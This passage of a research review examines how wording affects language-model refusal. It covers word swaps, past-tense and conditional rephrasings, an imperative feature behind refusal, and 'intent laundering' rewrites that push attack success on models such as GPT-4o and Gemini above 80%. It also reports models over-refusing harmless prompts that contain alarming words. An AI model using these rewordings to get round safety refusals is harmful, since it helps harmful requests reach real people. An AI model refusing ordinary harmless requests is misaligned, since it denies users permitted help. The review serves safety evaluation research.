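|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | +10 | −16 | −1 |
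| Qwen3.5-2B | +38 | −20 | +3 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | +37 | −11 | +1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | +46 | −9 | less than +1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +49 | −8 | less than +1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +29 | −23 | +4 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | +18 | −12 | +2 |
| Phi-4-mini | +11 | −17 | +1 |

Most of the lost refusals did not turn into harmful answers. One possible reason is that some became responses that changed the subject to something safer without saying so, which the judge didn't count as refusals. Another is that some of the replacements changed what the prompt asked for. When the researchers used two other models to check whether the edited prompts still made the same request, one accepted 58% of them and the other 71%. On the prompts that both accepted, the refusal rate fell by only 1 to 10 points. Changing a single word seems to have a real but modest effect on whether models refuse harmful requests.

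Replacing the most influential word often lowered refusal more on harmless prompts than on harmful ones. In the largest Qwen model, refusal fell by 29 points on harmless OR-Bench prompts and by 8 on harmful ones. Replacing an unimportant word in the harmless prompts lowered refusal by no more than 5 points in any model. Llama was an exception, as its refusal fell by 5 points on harmless prompts and 23 on harmful ones, but it had refused only 13% of the harmless prompts before the edit.

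Steering produced a similar gap. At the strongest setting Zhang and colleagues tried on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, it reduced refusal of harmless OR-Bench prompts by 21.5 points and refusal of harmful ones by 4.1. Refusal of harmful requests seems to depend on something besides the alarming word.

### The past-tense jailbreak

Wording includes grammar as well as alarming words. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, had a language model turn JailbreakBench's 100 harmful requests into questions about the past. The same edit would turn a harmless request like "Write a recipe for tomato soup" into "How did people make tomato soup?"

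GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 1% of direct requests. Rewriting each request once in the past tense raised this to 57%, and making 20 attempts per request raised it to 88%. Other models of the time were less vulnerable. After 20 attempts, the success rate was 53% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 27% for Llama-3 8B. These figures are based on GPT-4's judgments of the answers. With a different judge, GPT-4o's rate after 20 attempts was 65% instead of 88%.

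All of these models are from 2024 or earlier, so the numbers are weak evidence about current systems. A question about the past can keep the word that names the harm, just as the harmless example keeps "tomato soup", so that word alone can't have guaranteed a refusal. It may still have made refusal more likely. The attack did worse on harassment, disinformation and sexual content, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggested, without testing it, that requests in these categories contain more conspicuous words.

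The change of tense may also have changed the request. A bit of history could answer the question of how people made tomato soup, but not a request for a recipe. Andriushchenko and Flammarion noticed that many of the answers counted as successes on OpenAI's o1 models were generic and less useful to an attacker. If the past tense worked only because it sounds more distant, the future tense might work equally well. It succeeded on 61% of requests with GPT-4o but only 5% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, again after 20 attempts.

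### Commands, questions and other forms

The past-tense rewording both turned commands into questions and changed the present to the past. Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *Mood Matters*, separated these changes by rewriting the same 100 harmful requests in seven other grammatical forms, including present, past and future questions, a passive question, a statement and a conditional. For the soup request, the present question might be "How do people make tomato soup?" and the passive one "How is tomato soup made?" These edits affect the whole sentence, so they are closer to paraphrases than to word-level edits, but they test whether refusal depends on grammatical form when the topic stays the same.

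Klerings and colleagues measured ASR@10 on 16 open models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters. They gave the original commands ten attempts as well, so repetition alone can't explain the differences. The conditional was the most effective form in every model, raising ASR@10 by between 15 points (Tulu-3 70B) and 71 points (Apertus 8B). Turning a command into a question raised success, and moving the question into the past raised it further, so both changes had contributed to the 2024 result. Larger models weren't consistently safer, and in three families the larger model was more sensitive to grammar.

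Statements were an exception. Gemma-2 2B, the model the researchers studied most closely, answered only 2 of the 100 harmful requests when they were phrased as statements, compared with 24 when they were phrased as conditionals. Avoiding the command form is therefore not enough to weaken refusal. Klerings and colleagues suggest that statements and commands may both express harmful intent more explicitly than the other forms do.

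### Does the new wording hide the harm?

A reworded request could get past a refusal because the model no longer recognizes it as harmful. To check, Klerings and colleagues built a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations. They calculated the average activation for harmful commands and for harmless commands on matching topics. The probe then compared each new prompt with the two averages:

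$$s(h) = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{harmful}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{harmless}})$$

Here h is the activation for the new prompt, and cos measures how closely two activations point in the same direction. The probe averages the score over the model's layers and labels the prompt harmful if the average is zero or more.

The probe was right about 70% of the time on new commands. It did about as well on the other seven forms, even though its averages came only from commands and the models' refusals varied a lot between forms. This suggests that the models still represented the harm but didn't always act on it. The evidence is limited because guessing would be right half the time, and a probe this weak could miss small changes. A model also may not use all the information a probe can find in its activations.

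If the harm remained visible, another signal must have been affecting the decision. The researchers looked for one in Gemma-2 2B using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into simpler components called features. They searched for features that fed into the refusal direction found by Arditi and colleagues and that differed between commands and conditionals. One such feature had an automatically generated label describing imperative verbs and commands.

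When the researchers strengthened the imperative feature, Gemma refused all 97 of the reworded harmful prompts it had previously answered. Strengthening randomly chosen features made it refuse only 18% on average. But strengthening the imperative feature also made it refuse 49% to 66% of the matching harmless prompts it had previously answered, depending on the form.

Weakening the feature had a much smaller effect. The model stopped refusing 23% of the ordinary harmful commands, but gave harmful answers to only 8%. Strengthening similar features in Qwen-2.5 7B and Llama-3.1 8B turned at least 97% of their harmful answers into refusals, while weakening them also had limited effects.

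Klerings and colleagues compare refusal to a soft AND-gate, because it usually needs both apparent harm and the form of a command. A command alone isn't enough, as three models refused at most 1% of everyday commands but at least 90% of harmful ones. They trace the pattern to training data. In the three collections they examined, commands made up 59% to 87% of the prompts they classified as commands or questions, and retraining on more varied grammar made refusal less sensitive to form.

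### Varying harm and alarming words separately

The studies so far changed the wording and tried to keep the harm constant. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) compared the two factors by sorting existing prompts into four groups of 120: harmful prompts with and without alarming words, and harmless prompts with and without them. Kwon fixed the word list and the labels before looking at the results. The results for Qwen2.5-1.5B were as follows.

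| Prompts | With alarming words | Without alarming words |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100% refused | 100% refused |
| Harmless | 59% refused | 8% refused |

Kwon then estimated the contribution of each factor with a logistic regression, which in this case has the form:

$$\log \frac{P(\text{refusal})}{1 - P(\text{refusal})} = \beta_0 + \beta_{\text{harm}} H + \beta_{\text{words}} W$$

The regression predicts the log-odds of refusal from two variables. H is 1 if the prompt is harmful and 0 if it is harmless, and W is 1 if the prompt contains alarming words and 0 if it doesn't. The estimated coefficient was 5.12 for H and 2.20 for W, so harm had a much larger effect on refusal than alarming words did.

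But this model refused every harmful prompt, so alarming words couldn't raise refusal of those prompts any further, and the size of the estimates isn't very reliable. Kwon therefore repeated the test on SmolLM2-1.7B, which refuses less often. It refused 66% of the harmful prompts with alarming words, 59% of the harmful prompts without them, and 12% of the harmless prompts with them. The estimates were 2.83 for harm and 0.55 for words, which means that harm multiplied the odds of refusal by about 17 and alarming words multiplied them by about 1.7.

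The comparison between harmless groups is less reliable, because all the prompts with alarming words came from XSTest and all the others from Alpaca. Kwon treats the gap between 59% and 8% as an upper limit on the effect of the words. The harmful groups don't have this problem, since both came from AdvBench, but many of its prompts are near-copies of each other, so 120 of them amount to fewer than 120 independent tests.

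Kwon's test compared different prompts with and without the listed words, whereas a word edit changes the words in a single prompt. A prompt with none of the listed words may still contain other words that affect the model. The harmful prompts also had similar phrasing, so the test couldn't measure the effect of grammar.

### Do the findings conflict?

On harmful prompts, alarming words made a difference of at most 7 points in Kwon's test, while replacing a word changed refusal by up to 23 points in tests by Zhang and colleagues. Changing the grammar raised ASR@10 by as much as 71 points. These numbers come from quite different experiments, so they may not conflict.

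| Test | Models | Harmful prompts | Change in wording | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, adding a word | Eight, up to 27B | 130 that models sometimes answered | One unrelated word | Refusals in ten responses |
| Zhang and colleagues, replacing a word | The same eight | Mostly OR-Bench prompts that models refused | One word for a synonym | Refusals in ten responses |
| Klerings and colleagues | Sixteen, 7B to 70B | 100 from JailbreakBench | Grammar of the whole request | Any harmful answer in ten attempts |
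| Kwon | Two, under 2B | 240 from AdvBench | Different prompts with and without listed words | Stock refusal phrases |

Part of the gap comes from the choice of measure, since at least one success is more likely in ten attempts than in one. In Gemma-2 2B, the most effective grammatical form raised the success rate over ten attempts (ASR@10) by 60 points, but by only 24 points when the model gave a single answer, choosing the most likely token at each step.

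The choice of prompts matters as well. In the regression that Kwon used, alarming words multiply the odds of refusal by a fixed amount, but the resulting change in percentage points depends on how often the model refused in the first place. An estimate of 2.20, as for Qwen2.5-1.5B, means multiplying the odds by about nine:

| Chance of refusal without the alarming word | With the alarming word |
|---|---|
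| 0.1% | 0.9% |
| 50% | 90% |
| 99% | 99.9% |

The same word would decide many borderline cases but would hardly matter in a request that is clearly harmless or blatantly harmful. Zhang and colleagues added words to prompts that models already answered some of the time, where an effect would be easy to see. Kwon's first model refused every harmful prompt, so an effect would have been invisible. Both results could be correct even if the models were equally sensitive to words.

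This suggests that refusal may require some sign of harm, and that wording then makes refusal more or less likely. Several results fit this explanation. Models almost never refused everyday commands, and "bomb" had less influence in plainly harmless prompts than in suspicious ones. Models usually still refused harmful requests after a word was replaced, and most refusals also remained when Klerings and colleagues weakened the imperative feature.

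The strongest trigger words are harder to explain this way, because appending them to ordinary, harmless prompts led to refusal rates of between 26% and 58%. The explanation only works if a word can signal harm by itself, as the responses that treated it as part of the request suggest. In that case, words and harm are not fully separate causes, because a model uses words as part of its evidence for harm. These results also count against a strict AND-gate, in which refusal requires both harm and trigger wording. They fit better with the two adding up, so that a strong enough signal from either can lead to refusal.

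A second difficulty is that wording sometimes has a very large effect. In the 2024 test, a single past-tense rewording raised the share of harmful requests GPT-4o answered from 1% to 57%. If every other response counts as a refusal, the odds of refusal fell by a factor of about 130, close to the factor of 167 implied by Kwon's estimate for harm in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The comparison is rough, since the models and prompts were different and the past tense may have changed what the requests meant. Even so, wording can do more than make small adjustments to a decision based on harm.

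None of these studies varied harm, alarming words and grammar in the same requests, so how much each one matters remains uncertain. The 2026 experiments used only open models with 70 billion parameters or fewer. The results for closed models come from 2023 and 2024 and are mixed. GPT-4 rarely refused XSTest's harmless questions despite their alarming words, but a change of tense was often enough to get a harmful answer from GPT-4o.

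## Which word edits keep the intent of a request?

A word edit keeps the intent of a request if a useful answer to the edited version would also answer the original. True synonyms usually pass this test, but programs often swap in words that aren't true synonyms, and deletions often fail it. No automatic check is reliable, so how far to trust a claim that an edit keeps the intent depends on how it was checked.

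### Three standards

Someone might ask a chatbot, "Tell me how to put lentils in tomato soup without my children noticing." An edited version could keep the request's literal meaning, its intent, or the usefulness of the answer to the cook. An edit often meets one of these standards but fails another.

| Edited request | Same literal meaning? | Same intent? | Equally useful answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
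| "Explain how to put lentils in tomato soup without my children noticing." | Yes | Yes | Very likely |
| "Could you tell me how to put lentils in tomato soup without my children noticing?" | No, it literally asks about ability | Yes | Very likely |
| "How did people put lentils in tomato soup without their children noticing?" | No | Unclear | Only if the answer includes a method |
| "Tell me how to put lentils in tomato soup." | No | No | Only by luck |
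| The original request, written in a code | Yes | Yes | Only if the model can read the code |

The intent standard works in one direction. If A(q) is the set of useful answers to the original request q, and A(q′) is the set of useful answers to the edited request q′, then the edit keeps the intent when:

$$A(q') \subseteq A(q)$$

Changing "lentils" to "red lentils" keeps the intent of the request, because any good answer about red lentils also helps someone who asked about lentils. Dropping "without my children noticing" changes the intent, because a recipe that leaves the lentils whole is a good answer to the shorter request but a bad one to the original. In general, an edit can keep the intent if it narrows the request, but widening the request lets in answers that the user couldn't use.

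Researchers can compare the literal meaning and intent of two prompts without running a model, but the usefulness standard requires an answer. Because the model refused the original request, there is no original answer for comparison, so a judge has to check whether the answer to the edited prompt would satisfy the original request.

### Similarity scores

Most word-level attacks check meaning with embeddings. A program converts the original text x and the edited text x′ into lists of numbers, e(x) and e(x′), and calculates the cosine of the angle between them:

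$$\mathrm{Sim}(x, x') = \frac{e(x) \cdot e(x')}{\lVert e(x) \rVert \, \lVert e(x') \rVert}$$

A score closer to 1 means the program rates the texts as more similar, and the attack discards any edit that scores below a threshold. Some attacks compare only the old word with the new one, some compare whole passages, and some do both.

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, tested both kinds of score on news articles that TextFooler had attacked. For single words, they used counter-fitted embeddings, which are adjusted to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart. The scores were 0.98 accurate at separating synonyms from antonyms, on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. They were only 0.63 accurate at separating synonyms that fit the context from synonyms of the same word in another sense. For instance, "commend" can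 replace "recommend" in "I highly recommend it", but "urge" can't. In a soup recipe, choosing a synonym for the wrong sense would turn "add the stock" into "add the inventory".

Similarity scores for whole passages are even worse at detecting changes in meaning. Chiang and Lee replaced between one and ten words and found that antonyms lowered the score about as little as synonyms did. Even random common words usually left it above 0.80, while attacks often set their threshold for accepting an edit at around 0.85 or lower. The original and edited passages share most of their words, and developers rarely train the encoders that produce these scores to detect such small differences. A similarity check could therefore miss a change from "without" to "with".

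A similarity threshold can also reject good edits. "My kids hate lentils, so how do I sneak some into their soup?" has the same intent as the original request but shares few of its words. Similarity doesn't measure intent, but it is a reasonable first filter for small changes.

The filter matters more when the candidate words are poor, and they often are, even when they come from a dictionary of synonyms. Chiang and Lee examined 26,600 replacements by an attack called PWWS, which takes its synonyms from WordNet. Only about 20% were synonyms of the original word in the sense used in the text, while about 75% were synonyms of it in some other sense. These percentages are approximate because software estimated the sense of each original word.

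### What people thought of the edits

In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) asked people to rate whether the edits made by two attacks on text classifiers preserved the text's meaning, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). They proposed an average of 4 as the minimum for a valid edit. TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28, and those from the genetic attack by Alzantot and colleagues averaged 2.70. In one film review, TextFooler changed "riveting" to "baffling" and "romantic ride" to "sappy motorbike". A grammar checker also found new errors in 38% of the edited texts.

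The score of 2.70 is compatible with the earlier finding by Alzantot and colleagues that 92.3% of volunteers' labels matched the original sentiment, because the score measures whether meaning was kept and the labels measure only sentiment. A review can lose much of its meaning and still be recognizably negative, so a label check is much easier to pass than a meaning check. Morris and colleagues also warn against asking people whether two texts are "similar", since people may say yes just because only a few words differ.

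They then raised TextFooler's similarity thresholds until people generally agreed that the edits preserved meaning, and added the grammar checker as a filter. Average ratings rose to between 3.94 and 4.18 on the three review datasets. The attack's success rate fell sharply on all five datasets they tried.

| Dataset | Success with original checks | Success with stricter checks |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% |
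| Yelp reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Short film reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI (entailment) | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI (entailment) | 95.1% | 14.8% |

This suggests that much of TextFooler's success came from edits that changed the meaning. Some of the lost successes may still have been valid, because strict thresholds also reject some edits that people would accept. Chiang and Lee noticed that many of the edits that passed just put a verb in the wrong form, which the grammar checker often missed. When they deliberately put an average of 4.37 verbs per text in the wrong form, the checker reported an average of 0.97 errors.

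Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) found a similar result in a larger study, *Adversarial GLUE*. They ran several attacks on five language tasks and reported that around 90% of the resulting examples either changed the meaning or misled human annotators. However, people never saw most of the rejected examples. Software had already removed 77% to 85% of the word-level examples, depending on the task, because they failed to fool other models or changed more than 15% of the words. Five people then labelled each remaining example, which passed if at least four of them agreed and the majority label matched the original. Going by the published filter rates, between 53% and 71% of the examples that people saw failed this test.

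Misspellings did best in all five tasks. On film reviews, people rejected 22% of the typo-based examples that reached them, compared with 63% of TextFooler's. Readers can usually work out that "bybble" in a sentence about a film should be "bubble", but they have no reason to think of "ride" when they see "motorbike".

Damage may also build up over several edits. In *Double Perturbation*, a 2021 study, annotators gave a text the same sentiment label after a synonym swap 85% of the time when the text was otherwise original, but only 71% of the time when an attack had already edited it. The test was small, with 100 attacks, and again checked only the label.

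These studies all involved classifiers. A request to a chatbot has no label to check, so people have to compare the original and edited requests themselves, and they may need to know the subject. Someone who never bakes might accept "baking powder" as a synonym for "baking soda", and the cake would fail. The same problem affects harmful requests in technical fields, where an annotator without the relevant training could miss a change that makes the answer useless.

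### Language models as judges

Having people read thousands of edited prompts is slow, so researchers often use language models instead. The two judge models that Zhang and colleagues used to check their edits came from different developers, and neither had helped to write the edits. They agreed on 80% of about 4,800 pairs of original and edited prompts, but some of that agreement would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

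$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The two judges had a kappa of 0.58, which is moderate. When the researchers repeated some of the questions, each judge agreed much more closely with its own earlier answers, at 0.89 and 0.98.

The disagreement was mostly in one direction. The more lenient judge accepted 882 pairs that the other rejected, and rejected only 81 that the other accepted. The two models seem to have applied different standards for what counts as the same request. Even when an edit replaced only an unimportant word, the stricter judge rejected between 14% and 19% of the results, while the lenient one rejected 3% to 5%. A paper that uses a single judge could therefore report a quite different rate of intent preservation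 if that judge were another model. Zhang and colleagues had no human annotations to show which judge was more accurate.

Judging the model's answer is a separate task with its own errors. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) collected over 7,000 human judgments of whether a response gave substantial help with an unsafe request. Matching stock refusal phrases had a kappa of only 0.37 with the human labels, compared with 0.79 for GPT-4o and 0.81 for a small model that the team trained for the task. Some models that had not been trained for the task did badly because their safety training made them refuse to assess the response.

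Rewording makes the answers harder to judge. Xie and colleagues found that some models just repeated a translated request, and others produced nonsense in reply to an encoded one. A persuasive rewording could produce a tidy list that looked helpful but didn't do what the user had asked. More recently, *PsychoSafe* (2026) ran 22,971 tests on a model trained to refuse reworded requests, and the judge counted nine responses as compliance. Inspection showed that none was a real jailbreak, because all nine were partly translated text or endless repetition.

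### Comparing the kinds of edit

SORRY-Bench compares different ways of rewording the same requests. It contains 440 unsafe requests, ten in each of 44 categories, all phrased as commands. Xie and colleagues rewrote each one in 20 ways and tested eight models from 2024 or earlier. They measured the fulfilment rate, the share of requests for which the model gave substantial help. With the original wording, this rate was 30% for GPT-4o and 35% for Llama-3 70B. The table shows how many percentage points it changed after rewording.

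| Variant | GPT-4o | Llama-3 70B | Range across eight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | +2 | −1 | −13 to +2 |
| Slang | +12 | +9 | −11 to +12 |
| Uncommon dialect | +14 | +10 | −4 to +14 |
| Technical terms | +19 | +10 | +8 to +19 |
| Role play | +5 | +8 | −4 to +30 |
| Misspellings | +5 | +1 | −2 to +12 |
| Four encodings | −30 to +16 | −35 to −32 | −68 to +16 |

Technical terms were the only style that made every model fulfil requests more often. The judge counted a request as fulfilled only if the response gave substantial help, so the rewritten requests must often have stayed close enough to the originals to get a relevant answer. Slang and dialect had mixed effects, and misspellings mostly had small ones.

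The results for encodings show why usefulness needs its own standard. An encoded request has the same content as the original, yet fulfilment fell to almost nothing in most models. Better safety can't explain the drop, because a model that readily answers harmful requests in plain English has no obvious reason to refuse them in code, and one Mistral model helped with 67% of the plain requests but at most 2% of the encoded ones. Xie and colleagues concluded that most models couldn't understand or carry out the encoded requests. GPT-4o, the most capable of the eight, became more compliant under two of the four encodings and less compliant under the other two. As models get better at decoding text, old results on encodings will become a poorer guide to their behaviour.

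Phrasing requests as questions slightly lowered fulfilment in six of the eight models, but Klerings and colleagues later found that turning commands into questions raised success. It is unclear why the results differ. The later study used different models and gave each prompt ten attempts, and the questions may also have been worded differently. For example, "Can you explain how to make soup?" and "How do people make soup?" are both questions, but only the first directly asks for help.

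The effect of a style evidently depends on the model, even when the rewritten requests come from the same benchmark. In the 2024 test, role play raised fulfilment by 28 and 30 points in the two most compliant models. In *PsychoSafe*, a newer model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, complied with 16.1% of the role-play versions, below its rate for the original requests, and with 21.8% of the slang versions, above that rate.

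These numbers don't directly measure whether an edit keeps the intent of a request, because a model might comply with a rewording that asks for something milder. The next table combines them with the checks on meaning. It includes some edits that go beyond single words, for comparison.

| Kind of edit | What usually survives | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | Intent, if the synonym fits the sense and the context | People gave TextFooler's edits 3.28 out of 5 for meaning (Morris and colleagues); two judges accepted 58% and 71% of swaps in harmful prompts (Zhang and colleagues) |
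| Function words | Intent, if the word is "the" or "please"; often not, if it is "with", "without" or "not" | Little direct evidence, since most classifier attacks leave these words alone |
| Technical or informal register | The topic and usually the intent, though the answer may suit a different reader | Technical terms raised fulfilment by 8 to 19 points; slang changed it by −11 to +12 (Xie and colleagues) |
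| Tense and mood | The topic; a past-tense question may only ask for history | Andriushchenko and Flammarion found many generic answers from o1 models |
| Misspelling | Literal meaning and intent, as long as people can read it | People rejected 22% of typos and 63% of TextFooler's edits in film reviews (Wang and colleagues) |
| Deletion | Intent, if the word was redundant; otherwise the request gets wider | Two judges accepted about a tenth of phrase deletions (Zhang and colleagues) |
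| Reordering | Intent, unless the order shows who does what to whom | No separate measurement in these studies |
| Masking or encoding | Everything, but only for a reader who can recover the hidden text | Fulfilment changed by −68 to +16 points (Xie and colleagues) |

The evidence is strongest for synonyms and misspellings, where people have checked the edits, but those checks come from classifier studies. There is almost no evidence on reordering words or changing function words. Both kinds of edit can leave the intent of a request unchanged or alter it completely. For example, reordering can turn "serve the soup before the salad" into "serve the salad before the soup".

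### When no neutral word exists

Zhang and colleagues tried to replace the most influential word in each harmful prompt with a synonym, and found a usable one for 64% of the prompts. For about a quarter, no word had the same meaning without a harmful association. For the remaining 11%, every suggested synonym failed basic checks, such as not repeating the word next to it.

The quarter isn't surprising, because the most influential word was usually the name of the harm. If harm is part of a word's meaning, a word with no harmful association can't mean the same thing. A softer word may exist, but it will be vaguer. The soup request has a harmless version of this problem. "Pulses" could replace "lentils", but it also covers chickpeas, which are much harder to hide.

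Even the 64% is too high, because the two judges rejected many of these swaps. Multiplying it by their acceptance rates of 58% and 71% suggests that in roughly 37% to 45% of the prompts, a single neutral word could replace the most influential one without changing the request's intent.

This limits what we can learn from the average effect of a word swap. Prompts without a neutral synonym drop out of the experiment, and they are probably the ones that name the harm most plainly, so the success rate for the remaining prompts can't be applied to the whole benchmark. But this limit applies only to replacing one word with another. A description of several words can avoid a harmful term and still identify the same thing, as "small flat legumes" does for lentils. Golchin and Wetter allow such descriptions in their method, which lets them edit more prompts, but a longer description has more chances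 to be slightly wrong.

### Deleting a phrase about evasion

Many benchmark requests end with a phrase such as "without getting caught". Golchin and Wetter regard these phrases as triggering cues, which make a request sound suspicious and which real attackers would avoid. This is one reason they consider AdvBench and HarmBench unrealistic. On this view, an editor can remove the phrase without changing the request's intent.

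Zhang and colleagues disagree. They deleted a phrase of this kind when it contributed more to refusal than any other part of the prompt, but they say that doing so changes the request. Their judges mostly agreed. The stricter one accepted 7% to 13% of the deletions across tests, and the lenient one accepted 9% to 12%. Some of the deleted phrases, such as "what steps", weren't about evasion, so these percentages don't measure the effect of deleting evasion phrases alone. Still, the two judges hardly differed over deletions, although they differed a lot over synonyms.

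The subset test explains why. A phrase about evasion adds a condition the answer has to meet. Once the phrase is deleted, a model can fully answer the shorter request without giving advice on avoiding detection, just as it can give the cook a lentil soup with visible lentils. Deleting such phrases from 23 harmful prompts lowered refusal by 17 to 36 percentage points, more than replacing a single word did in most models. But if the model is now answering a different question, that drop is weak evidence of how easily someone could get an answer to the original one.

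Sometimes, though, the rest of the request already implies the condition, as in "plan a surprise party for my sister without her finding out". A surprise party is secret by definition, so deleting the last four words changes nothing. Some of the phrases in AdvBench may be redundant in the same way. Whether a phrase is redundant depends on the request, so a rule that deletes all such phrases will sometimes remove something the user wanted.

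### Does an invented setting keep the intent?

Golchin and Wetter also move requests out of the real world. Their procedure, intent laundering, replaces alarming words with neutral ones and can turn real people and institutions into parts of an invented setting, such as a game world. They claim that this strictly preserves the malicious intent and all the relevant details. If so, the procedure's high success rates show that models are easy to fool, but if not, some of the successes may be answers to harmless questions about games.

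The case for their claim is that a method often works the same way whatever story surrounds it. A fairy-tale cook who wants to hide lentils from a prince can boil them until soft and blend them into the soup. A parent can do the same, and the reader only has to change the names back. Golchin and Wetter also have a judge rate each answer for safety and practicality. They count an attempt as a success only if the answer is both unsafe and practical, so an answer that works only inside the game should fail.

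Moving a request into a fictional setting may not keep its intent, because an invented setting can have its own rules. If the fairy-tale cook makes the lentils invisible with a spell, the answer works in the story but is useless in a real kitchen. The setting can also be part of the content. Someone who asks which local shops sell red lentils needs facts about real shops, which a story about an imaginary market can't supply. Similarly, a harmful request about a particular institution may depend on details that disappear when the institution becomes fictional. The practicality check helps rule out answers that rely on magic, but it doesn't necessarily catch missing details, because an answer can be practical in general and still leave out what the original request needed.

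This suggests that the claim holds for some requests but not others. It is most plausible when the user wants a general method, and least plausible when the answer depends on facts about a real place or organization. Requests for abusive writing fall in between. An insulting speech about an invented people harms nobody as it stands, but someone could make it harmful by changing a few names.

Zhang and colleagues also provide indirect evidence about refusal. They edited harmful and harmless prompts by adding hand-picked words that suggested fiction, and this had no clear effect on whether the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model refused. Refusals fell by an average of 2.9 percentage points, with a margin of error that included zero. This doesn't contradict Golchin and Wetter, because a single word is a much weaker signal than a whole invented world. But if a fictional label alone does little, invented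 settings may succeed because they remove alarming words or because they change the request itself. Only the first explanation would support the claim that the intent survives.

A fairer test would hide the edited prompt from the judge. The judge would see the original request and the answer, with any invented names changed back, and decide whether the answer fulfills that request. People who know the subject could check a sample, and the researchers could report results separately for general methods, facts about real organizations, and abusive writing.

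## How much do word edits raise harmful compliance?

Estimates range from almost nothing to more than 80 percentage points, depending on how much of the request the researchers change and how they score the answers. When Zhang and colleagues replaced one word, the share of harmful responses rose by at most 4 points. When Golchin and Wetter rewrote whole requests, it rose by 69 to 85 points.

### Alarming words and near-copies in the benchmarks

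Golchin and Wetter developed intent laundering to test the criticism that models refuse AdvBench and HarmBench requests because of their wording. They listed the 40 most common words, word pairs and three-word phrases in the two benchmarks combined, and found an unusual number of triggering cues. Some cues, such as "steal", are alarming by themselves, while others, such as "without getting caught", are made of ordinary words and are alarming only within a harmful request.

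They argue that real attackers hide their purpose, so a benchmark full of openly criminal language makes models look safer than they are. That is plausible for skilled attackers, but some people with harmful aims may be careless, and they base the claim on general security research, not on records of what people type. A word count also can't show which words cause refusals.

To look for near-copies, they converted every request into an embedding and compared all the pairs. Over 11% of AdvBench's requests had a similarity of 0.99 or more with another request. At a looser threshold of 0.85, about 89% had a match, compared with just over 6% of an equally large sample of school maths problems. HarmBench was less repetitive. At 0.85, 16% of its requests had a match, compared with 3.5% of maths problems.

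These numbers may overstate the repetition, since similarity scores often miss small differences in meaning, but some of it is clearly real. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) counted 24 requests for bomb-making instructions among AdvBench's 520, so a model that reliably refuses that request gets credit for it 24 times.

Before testing any models, Golchin and Wetter kept one request from each group of near-copies. This left 207 requests from AdvBench and 200 from HarmBench. They later added 288 from StrongREJECT, leaving out the 25 that came from AdvBench.

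### Rewriting whole requests

GPT-5.1 rewrote each request to remove the alarming language, often by moving the request to an invented setting. These rewrites change far more than single words, since they can alter the phrasing, the setting and the people or institutions involved together. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) before and after one rewrite.

| Model | AdvBench | HarmBench | StrongREJECT |
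|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.9% → 82.6% | 11.0% → 78.5% | 0.3% → 86.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 (Sonnet 4 on StrongREJECT) | 2.4% → 79.7% | 8.5% → 70.5% | 1.0% → 74.0% |
| Grok 4 | 17.9% → 90.8% | 36.0% → 80.0% | 20.5% → 93.4% |
| GPT-4o | 0.0% → 81.2% | 0.5% → 89.0% | 0.0% → 84.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.1% → 91.8% | 14.0% → 80.5% | 1.7% → 93.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.0% → 89.4% | 5.0% → 79.5% | 0.3% → 91.7% |
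| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.3% → 92.3% | 21.5% → 81.0% | 8.7% → 96.5% |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.5% → 87.0% | 4.0% → 70.5% | 1.4% → 84.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.5% → 85.0% | 4.5% → 78.5% | 0.7% → 83.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0% → 95.7% | 0.5% → 83.0% | 0.7% → 94.1% |
| Mean | 3.86% → 87.54% | 10.55% → 79.10% | 3.54% → 88.06% |

The smallest rise was 44 points, for Grok 4 on HarmBench, partly because Grok already answered over a third of the original requests. The method worked about as well on StrongREJECT, which was not used to design it, as on AdvBench. Four of the models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5) date from 2024. The researchers kept reasoning low or off where they could, so the models might resist the method better with more reasoning.

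GPT-5.1 also judged the answers. In separate calls, it rated each answer's safety and practicality on five-point scales, based on the harm in the original request. An answer rated only "moderately unsafe" or "moderately applicable" counted as a failure. Answers to the original requests only had to be unsafe, not practical. This looser rule could only have raised the starting rates, so it can't explain the jump.

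The practicality check made very little difference. On AdvBench, 88.16% of the answers to rewritten requests were unsafe and 87.54% were both unsafe and practical. The gap was just as small on StrongREJECT and only slightly larger on HarmBench. Either nearly all the unsafe answers were practical, or the check was too easy to pass.

Three human experts rated 100 of the answers. The judge agreed with the experts' majority rating 90% of the time on safety and 94% on practicality, while the experts agreed with each other 82% and 77% of the time. If nearly all the answers were practical, a judge that called every answer practical would also score highly, so the 94% is less useful than the 90%. If every disagreement about safety were a false success, the true ASR would be about 10 points lower, or 17 points lower at the bottom of the confidence interval. That would still leave an ASR of about 70%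 on AdvBench, so judging errors of this size can't explain the rise.

The cause of the rise is less clear. Golchin and Wetter conclude that alarming words are largely responsible for refusals, but their rewrites also changed the setting and sentence structure. They didn't test changing only the setting or only the alarming words. Changing grammar alone can have large effects. In Kwon's test, two small models still refused most of the AdvBench requests that contained no listed alarming words.

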